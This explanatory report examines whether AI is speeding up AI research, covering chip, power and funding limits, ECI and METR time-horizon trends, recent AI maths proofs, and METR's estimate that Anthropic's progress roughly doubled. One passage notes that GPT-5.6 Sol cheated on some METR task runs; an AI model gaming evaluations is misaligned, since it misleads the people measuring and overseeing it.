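Everything so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips, but the actual stock is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The compute used to train notable models has grown even faster, four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although there is little public data on models released after 2024. At those rates, the share of the world's chips used by the largest training runs would grow tenfold within seven or eight years. Growth in training compute will have to slow eventually unless chip production speeds up.

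The supply of fast memory is also a constraint. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory, and it has to read a language model's parameters again and again as it generates text. Without enough fast memory, a processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips use, and new memory factories, like new processor factories, take years to build.

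Electricity is harder to add quickly than chips. A million H100s draw 0.7 gigawatts, and the servers and cooling around them can roughly double that, to more than a large nuclear reactor produces. A company can take delivery of the chips within months, but a power station or transmission line usually takes years, and local residents may object. Cunningham and colleagues cite reporting by *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. Some of them will presumably be built later in places with less opposition, which delays the added computing power but may not reduce it much in the end.

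Money could run out sooner than land or electricity. Barnett cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, spending on it must grow about 2.5-fold a year. An industry that started by spending 1% of the world's output on AI hardware and increased its spending at that rate would need all of the world's output after five years. So computing capacity can keep growing at its present rate for only a few more years unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster.

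AI progress also depends on investors continuing to fund it. The revenue of AI companies has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic growing faster, but outside investment still pays for most of their spending. The gap that investors have to fill can widen even when revenue grows faster than spending. Suppose an industry spends three dollars on hardware for every dollar it earns, and that spending grows 2.5-fold a year and revenue threefold. Revenue catches up after about six years, but after five years the gap is 25 times as large as it was at the start. Investors might well stop funding the industry before revenue catches up. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, doubts that data centres built at today's costs can earn back the investment.

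AI progress could also loosen these limits. If better models bring in more revenue, companies can buy more chips, which lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues say this is clearly happening already within individual companies. They expect this loop to be slower than the software loop because data centres take time to build.

### Which limits slow the loop, cap it or delay it

A shortage of chips, power or money has very different effects before and after AI can do the research by itself. Before that point, a shortage mainly delays the start of the loop. If AI that can replace human researchers takes a hundred times as much training compute as today's models, companies will reach that amount in about three years if compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If shortages cut the growth to twofold a year, it will take between six and seven years. Better algorithms would shorten both times.

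Once the research is automated, the software loop can run on the chips a company already owns. A fall in investment would then do much less to stop it, as long as the company could pay its electricity bill. The need for experiments would slow the loop, and if compute and labour are complements, it would also cap the speed of progress until more chips arrived. This limit is the most likely to stop a software-only explosion, but the available estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, range from about zero to more than 2.

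Heat and slow construction would mainly delay the loops that run through chip design and chip production, by adding years to each round. Landauer's limit would cap the efficiency of ordinary chips, but they are still perhaps 250,000 times less efficient than the limit allows, so the loop would transform computing long before reaching it.

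## Are AI capabilities improving at a rising rate?

If AI were improving itself at a growing pace, models would improve faster each year than the year before. Outsiders can look for this by testing the models, even if they don't know whether people or AI did the research. They need a scale that covers both weak and strong models, and enough measurements to show whether progress is steady or keeps accelerating.

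### Two ways to compare old and new models

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, and most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models learn to ace a test soon after it appears, and somebody then writes a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old scores. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models get nearly everything right.

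For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI gets around this by combining at least four benchmark scores for each model, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. It then fits a curve of a kind that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

predicted score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If enough models have results on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the same scale can measure a weak model from 2023 and a strong one from 2026, even though no single benchmark suits both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

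A straight line on the ECI already represents exponential growth in effective compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points, so if effective compute grew tenfold every year, the score would rise by a steady 15 points or so a year.

METR measures a model's time horizon in human working time. It gives models software tasks that people have also done, and fits a curve to each model's success rate against the time the tasks took people. Success falls as tasks get longer, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which the model may finish in minutes. METR plots horizons on a logarithmic axis, where a straight line means a constant doubling time.

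On either measure, progress can speed up in two ways. A change such as a better training method could make the line steeper once, after which it would stay straight with a shorter doubling time. A self-reinforcing loop should instead make the line keep bending upward.

### The ECI sped up once

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warns that data from before 2023 are very uncertain. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year.

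| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, to GPT-5. It rose by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, or about 16 if we measure to GPT-6 Astra instead. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score runs from 159 to 166, so the rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 could have been anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year.

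Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the shape of the trend more formally by comparing eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola. The analysts fitted each curve to only the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the process. This is fairer than fitting the whole history at once, which favours flexible curves because they can follow every fluctuation. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. But several curves that keep bending upward predicted nearly as well, so the shape of the trend remains uncertain.

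On a fourth measure, an index based on the coding test WeirdML, a single straight line fit the data best, showing no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies have not trained their models for much. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the rate of progress hard to detect.

The acceleration of 2024 came too early to be good evidence of a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues start counting AI's help to engineers from February 2025, when the steeper trend was already several months old. A simpler explanation is that companies had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct results, and to use more computation for each answer.

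The ECI figures also cover only models that outsiders can test. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR had access to unreleased models for its November study of Anthropic and estimated that scores on AECI, the company's internal index, had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025.

### METR's shrinking doubling times

METR's figures seem to show a more persistent acceleration. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

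METR's three doubling times cover overlapping periods, however, so a single change of pace could produce them. If the doubling time fell once, in 2024, the average since 2019 would include mostly slow years, the average since 2023 fewer, and the average since 2024 hardly any. Each average would be shorter than the one before, even if the pace had been constant since the change.

Using separate periods avoids this problem. The rounded horizons in the table below are from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

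| Period | Horizon at start | Horizon at end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 (March 2023 to December 2024) | 4 minutes | 40 minutes | 194 days |
| o1 to GPT-5 (December 2024 to August 2025) | 40 minutes | 3 hours | 107 days |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (August 2025 to February 2026) | 3 hours | 12 hours | 91 days |

The large drop in doubling time after the first period is hard to explain by noise. The smaller drop after the second depends on rounding. If we use METR's January estimate of 214 minutes for GPT-5 instead of three hours, the last two doubling times become 96 and 104 days, so growth slowed slightly.

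Neither version deserves much confidence, because the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if GPT-5's horizon were known exactly, that interval allows a doubling time since GPT-5 of anywhere from 43 to about 320 days.

### The ceiling on METR's tasks

The interval is wide because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as ones it usually completes. METR explained in a progress report that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. It has since added longer tasks, but by January people had been timed on only five of the 31 long tasks, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

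Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans can create a false acceleration. If METR overestimated every time by half, the whole trend line would move up but its slope would stay the same. If it overestimated only the long tasks, by a factor of two, the newest models would appear to have gained a doubling that never happened. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also criticizes the sample of people METR timed as too small and biased. That makes the absolute time horizons doubtful, but it affects the trend only if the bias differs between short and long tasks.

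In the spring of 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. At a doubling time of four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress, so the result cannot show whether growth had sped up.

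METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. That would mean a roughly constant doubling time, although noise in the data could hide a small decrease in that time.

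### Why a test that jumps from 5% to 98% is no help

Dramatic gains on a single benchmark are even harder to interpret. Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount every six months. On a test that follows the ECI formula, its scores might be 2%, 12%, 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8%. Although ability grew steadily, the jump from 12% to 88% looks like a breakthrough and the last few scores look like stagnation.

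The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Models became much better at this kind of mathematics, but the two scores don't show whether improvement sped up, slowed down or stayed steady in between. The test can no longer measure the rate of improvement, because even a vastly better model could score only 2.4 points more. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning, are also now too close to the maximum to measure it.

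### How precise would the data have to be?

Suppose that capability, measured by time horizon or effective compute, now doubles in 120 days. The doubling time could stay constant, or each doubling could take 10% less time than the one before: 120 days, then 108, then 97, and so on. In the second case, the doubling times add up to 1,200 days, so the formula gives infinite capability after about three years and three months.

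| | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 8-fold | 68-fold |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 11-fold | 480-fold |

Starting from a horizon of 12 hours, the two cases lead to horizons of about 99 and 132 hours after one year. To tell them apart with one measurement, METR would have to get within about 15% of the true value. After two years, the predictions are 810 and 5,700 hours, and the measurement could be off by a factor of up to 2.6 in either direction. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate, so a measurement that uncertain might not distinguish the two cases even after two years. Averaging over several models helps, but the benefit is smaller because METR tests them all on the same tasks.

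In practice, acceleration is harder to detect because nobody knows the starting doubling time exactly. A constant doubling time of 82 days would give the same 480-fold increase after two years as the accelerating case. The two cases would differ only between the start and the end, with a 22-fold increase after one year in the constant case and an 11-fold increase in the accelerating one. A researcher would therefore need good measurements at the start, middle and end.

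The ECI is precise enough for a rough version of this test. If each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 points, a constant doubling time of 120 days would raise the best score by about 14 points each year. In the accelerating case, the score would rise by about 16 points in the first year and 24 in the second. It actually rose by about 13 points in the year from September 2024 and by about 17 in the next. Even with an error of roughly three points either way, 17 is well short of 24.

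The public data are thus evidence against a doubling time that shrinks by 10% with each doubling, but they don't rule out a slower acceleration. If each doubling took 3% less time than the last, the ECI would rise by 14 points in the first year and 16 in the second, which is close to what happened. The formula would still reach infinity after about 11 years.

Even a clear upward bend in METR's series would not prove that AI was improving itself. A job that takes a person a month consists largely of shorter jobs, and a model that learns to notice and correct its own mistakes might suddenly move from week-long tasks to year-long ones. Its time horizon would rise sharply even though its other abilities had improved only a little.

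### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

The most striking claims about recent models are in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. They had worked on it for about six weeks. He released the proof as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the code states the right problem and contains no hidden assumptions, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains.

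Two organisations that specialise in Lean, the Lean Focused Research Organisation and the Mathlib Initiative, quickly reviewed the code and said on 21 November that they were confident the proof was correct, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny before it awards its million-dollar prize for a solution. Although a computer has checked the proof, Alpöge told readers that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

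The other results have been checked to different degrees. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that govern how fluids move. Mathematicians told AFP that the proof appeared correct, but nobody had fully vetted it. Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, said OpenAI had followed the same route as the two of them (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

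In October, OpenAI released a proof about matrix multiplication, the basic operation in modern AI. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n raised to some power, and the proof lowers the best known upper limit on that power from about 2.37 to 2.25. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians have written up the argument and extended it. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart, and that Google's AI agents posted six papers in one day. No outside expert had checked any of Google's papers by late November.

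It is reasonable to be cautious about unchecked claims. In October 2025, OpenAI staff said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, then withdrew the claim after it emerged that the model had only found existing solutions (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). The Riemann proof is much better supported and is very strong evidence of how capable current systems are. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find a proof.

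The proof is much weaker evidence about the rate of improvement. Bauschard thinks the most important fact is that the full proof came only three months after a partial result in August, when Anthropic stressed that it had not proved the hypothesis. But nobody can say how much more ability the full proof required, so the three months can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement. A steadily improving system could also solve several famous problems in a short time if they were similarly difficult for it. The amount of effort also varied. OpenAI's attempt on Navier–Stokes reportedly used 10,000 AI systems and cost $15 million, and a company willing to spend that much can solve a problem sooner without having a better model.

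### Tasks without an answer key

Results in mathematics and programming may also overstate AI progress in general, because these subjects have checkable answers, which make it easy to train models on them with reinforcement learning. All three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration depend heavily on these two subjects.

METR's November update includes tasks that require more judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weaker at such work, but not how fast they are improving, because each task was measured only once.

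OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to showing a trend for real work. It reports that the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Progress was rapid enough that by October the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. But they still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, even though METR had put the best models' horizon at 12 hours or more since February.

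Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. He calculates that the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The stricter success rate probably doesn't fully explain this, because the 80% horizon on METR's own tasks is shorter than the 50% horizon but has grown at a similar rate. Naam may well be right that progress on messy work is slower, but his comparison covers only four months, about one doubling on METR's trend, and the mix of tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave their agents could have changed over that time.

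## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic. In November 2026, after eleven weeks inside the company, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because its researchers used AI. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed it from the public version. Most other evidence comes from AI companies' own figures, many of which measure how much of the work AI does rather than how fast the models improve.

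### Code, tasks and progress

A laboratory can produce much more code without improving its models much faster. Suppose its engineers spend a fifth of their time writing code. If AI writes all of it instantly, they might produce ten times as much code but finish their projects only 1.25 times as fast. If those projects then have to wait for chips, the models may improve at almost the old pace.

More code and quicker tasks contribute to the feedback loop only if they lead to better AI sooner, because the better AI speeds up the next round of research.

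Even the time saved on a single task is hard to judge. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a 2025 experiment in which METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The models tested are now long out of date. By February 2026, METR had new data suggesting that later models speed programmers up, but its method of measuring the effect had become unreliable.

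Even a real gain in engineering speed produces a smaller gain in overall AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast, overall AI progress becomes only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. It gives three reasons: engineering is only part of the research labour, finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, with the rest coming from more training compute and data.

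In an illustration with invented numbers, a 1.6-fold gain in engineering raises total research labour by 50%. If labour and experiments matter equally, research effort rises by the square root of 1.5, or about 22%. If better algorithms supply 70% of progress, the models improve about 16% faster. To double the pace of progress, AI would therefore have to speed up researchers far more than twofold.

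### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

To estimate the pace of progress directly, METR needed data that AI companies normally keep secret. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models free of charge for the work.

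thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could see. METR had test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become, and figures for the computing power used in each kind of training. It also knew how many people worked on the research, which of them Anthropic credited with particular advances, and how much the company spent on running AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

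METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. The published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them relied on the removed evidence. But the full data might not settle the question. According to METR, much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

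Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors speed up too, and so increase the risks that worry METR. His concern is reasonable, but the cuts leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

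Anthropic has incentives both for and against reporting faster progress. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress might attract investors. But a finding that AI had doubled the pace would bring the company to a threshold at which it has promised stronger safety measures. According to thezvi, METR's own staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the result is unlikely to simply reflect their expectations.

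### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the trend in Anthropic's scores has been 1.9 times as steep since October 2025 as it was before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR says Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. On METR's graph, the later trend is about 29 AECI points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. If a point on AECI represents as much effective compute as a point on the public index, effective compute grew about tenfold a year on the earlier trend and about 86-fold on the later one, and its doubling time fell from about 110 days to 57.

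METR's result depends partly on three models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training these models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

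This may help explain why the public index shows nearly steady progress over the same period. But the index follows the best model from any company, and Anthropic could have sped up partly by catching up with its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate dropped from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to real progress, and 1.9 could still be right. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

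The shape of the trend is also disputed. In dprkay's Shortform (2026), a reader redraws METR's graph and suggests that scores jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. For example, if 4.5 of the 29 points gained in a year came from a single jump, the remaining 24.5 points would be about 1.6 times the old yearly gain. METR argues that the change was not only a jump, and dprkay agrees that the pace changed too. But with so few models since October 2025, a jump is hard to distinguish from a steeper trend.

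Like other benchmark indexes, AECI may overstate overall progress because it covers tasks with easily checked answers, and METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because the index is internal and some of the models are unreleased. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

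The index can also miss improvements that matter for research. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5, although Anthropic found it noticeably better for internal work. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi guesses that the score understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic didn't give it the broad range of skills that a public model needs.

METR's overall estimate therefore has a wider range than the confidence interval for AECI. METR thinks Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Even the low end would mean that progress had sped up, but it would not show that the speed-up was still growing, since a single change of pace in October 2025 could produce the same result.

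### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

Computing power is the obvious alternative explanation, because companies can improve their models faster by spending more on training. Anthropic uses more training compute each year, but METR is confident that this growth has not sped up. Growth at the old rate can't explain why progress became faster.

METR also considered hiring, new training data and a major research breakthrough as causes of the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that any of these might have started it but that METR doesn't think they can explain why it lasted. A breakthrough, for instance, may bring rapid gains for a few months, but progress should slow once researchers have exploited it, unless another follows. METR therefore thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew during 2026. Its best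 guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October.

This 80% is a share of the increase in the pace of progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for METR's lower and upper figures, and for the case where AI caused only half of the increase.

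| Pace compared with the earlier rate | Pace from AI alone, if AI caused half the increase | Pace from AI alone, if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.24 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 times | 1.72 times |
| 3 times | 2 times | 2.6 times |

AI could therefore have made a modest or a very large difference. METR calls its attribution of the speedup to AI substantially uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that attribution from the public version. METR makes a stronger case that progress sped up than it does for AI's exact share of the speedup.

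Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls in October, those using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and even correct answers would describe individual productivity, which can rise much more than the whole company's.

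METR was just as sceptical when Anthropic used a staff survey in February 2026 to support the opposite conclusion, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the survey too small and its questions too crude to support it. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

### Could researchers really be ten times as fast?

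Researchers could become ten times faster while overall progress doubles. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra starts from that doubling and works out how much faster researchers would have to be to produce it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply the whole increase. Suppose compute used to account for a share c of progress. Then algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of

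(2 − c)/(1 − c).

This comes to 2.5 if c is a third and 3 if c is a half. Cotra also arrives at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, research effort is proportional to the square root of labour. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten, because several months of fast progress have already used up some of the easier improvements. She compares this to a time warp in which researchers get ten days of work done for each day that passes outside.

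Her estimate is close to the staff's figure of 12, but the agreement isn't strong evidence for either. If labour counts for only a third of research effort, as in the estimate of Anthropic's feedback loop discussed earlier, the required gain in labour is the cube of the gain in algorithmic progress. Labour would then have to grow 8 to 27 times, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If progress has sped up only 1.3 times, a much smaller gain in labour would be enough.

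Cotra's calculation explains why people inside a laboratory could feel that their work had changed completely while the models improved only twice as fast. It also means that AI has to keep helping more just to maintain the new pace, because faster research uses up the easier improvements sooner and Anthropic isn't hiring people fast enough to make up for it.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them and much less by doing research on its own. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish summarized the findings as showing that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

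### What Anthropic had already reported

In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and internal systems in May, compared with a few percent before February 2025. In August, the company said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga (2026). These figures measure how much of the code Claude writes, which is weak evidence of how long the research takes.

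Anthropic's measure of research work is more informative. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends on those models' judgement.

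Claude's 26% share of the work can't by itself explain a doubling of research speed. Even if Claude did its share instantly, the rest would take as long as before, and research would go only about a third faster. AI must also be speeding up work that people lead, as Anthropic's staff told METR.

Anthropic's statements about the overall pace were more cautious than METR's. In August, Benzinga reported, the company said AI had significantly increased research speed but had not doubled it. It had become less confident of this, partly because its most concrete task tests had begun to saturate. In September, it still reported no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. That month, it published an estimate with Claude Opus 5.5 that put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

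The private version of the August report was less certain. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a speed-up of more than two times plausible. Brinsa adds that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one early indicator in the private figures. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

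The number matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company intends to take as its models become more dangerous. One threshold is a dramatic acceleration of progress. Anthropic reaches it when its models improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its own AI development.

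METR's finding and Anthropic's more cautious statements could both be right, for three reasons:

- Anthropic's August report assessed the models it had in mid-July, while METR's estimate is for October and includes newer models.
- METR compares the recent pace with the trend before October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained. If that was 17 points a year and the trend was 15, a recent pace of 29 would be 1.9 times the trend but only 1.7 times the fastest pace.
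- METR's figure covers acceleration from all causes. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which isn't quite a twofold acceleration caused by AI.

The disagreement therefore seems to be partly about what to count. Cotra reads the policy as requiring that overall progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause, without subtracting the part other causes explain. On her reading, Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

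McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a separate analysis from Anthropic of where the company stood under its policy.

### Research that AI still does badly

OpenAI said in September that it had achieved its goal of building an "automated research intern", and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition covers only what the system can do, so OpenAI could meet it without improving its models any faster. The intern would save little time if people took almost as long to describe and check a task as to do it themselves.

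Ramez Naam thinks that figures from real work show how far AI is from running research alone. OpenAI's agents still fail on most of the internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam argues that the agents are improving more slowly than benchmarks suggest, because benchmarks use only tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, which leaves out much of the mess of ordinary work. He thinks Google's published data on its own use of AI support the same conclusion.

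Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so his findings don't directly contradict METR's. An agent that often fails can also still save a lot of time. Suppose a researcher has a task that takes three hours by hand, spends 15 minutes giving it to an agent and checking the result, and does it by hand if the agent fails. At the 46% success rate that OpenAI's agents reached in October, the average time falls to a little under two hours, which makes the researcher about 1.6 times as fast. The gain would disappear if errors were hard to spot or checking took much longer.

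A harder test is whether AI can carry a project from a research question to a convincing result. In two case studies for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

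Two cases are too few to show how often AI fails at research, and people who have worked on a question may prefer their own approach. But the result fits with what Anthropic's staff told METR. AI now does much of the engineering, while people still make many of the decisions about what is worth trying and what a result means. Faster engineering can speed up the whole project, but these decisions will limit the gain unless AI gets better at them too.

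Dwarkesh Patel points out that mathematics also looked out of reach shortly before AI began solving open problems, which is a good reason not to expect such failures to last. This comparison works best for AI research with a clear measure of success, such as making training cheaper. It works less well for choosing a research question, because no computer can check that choice as it can check a proof.

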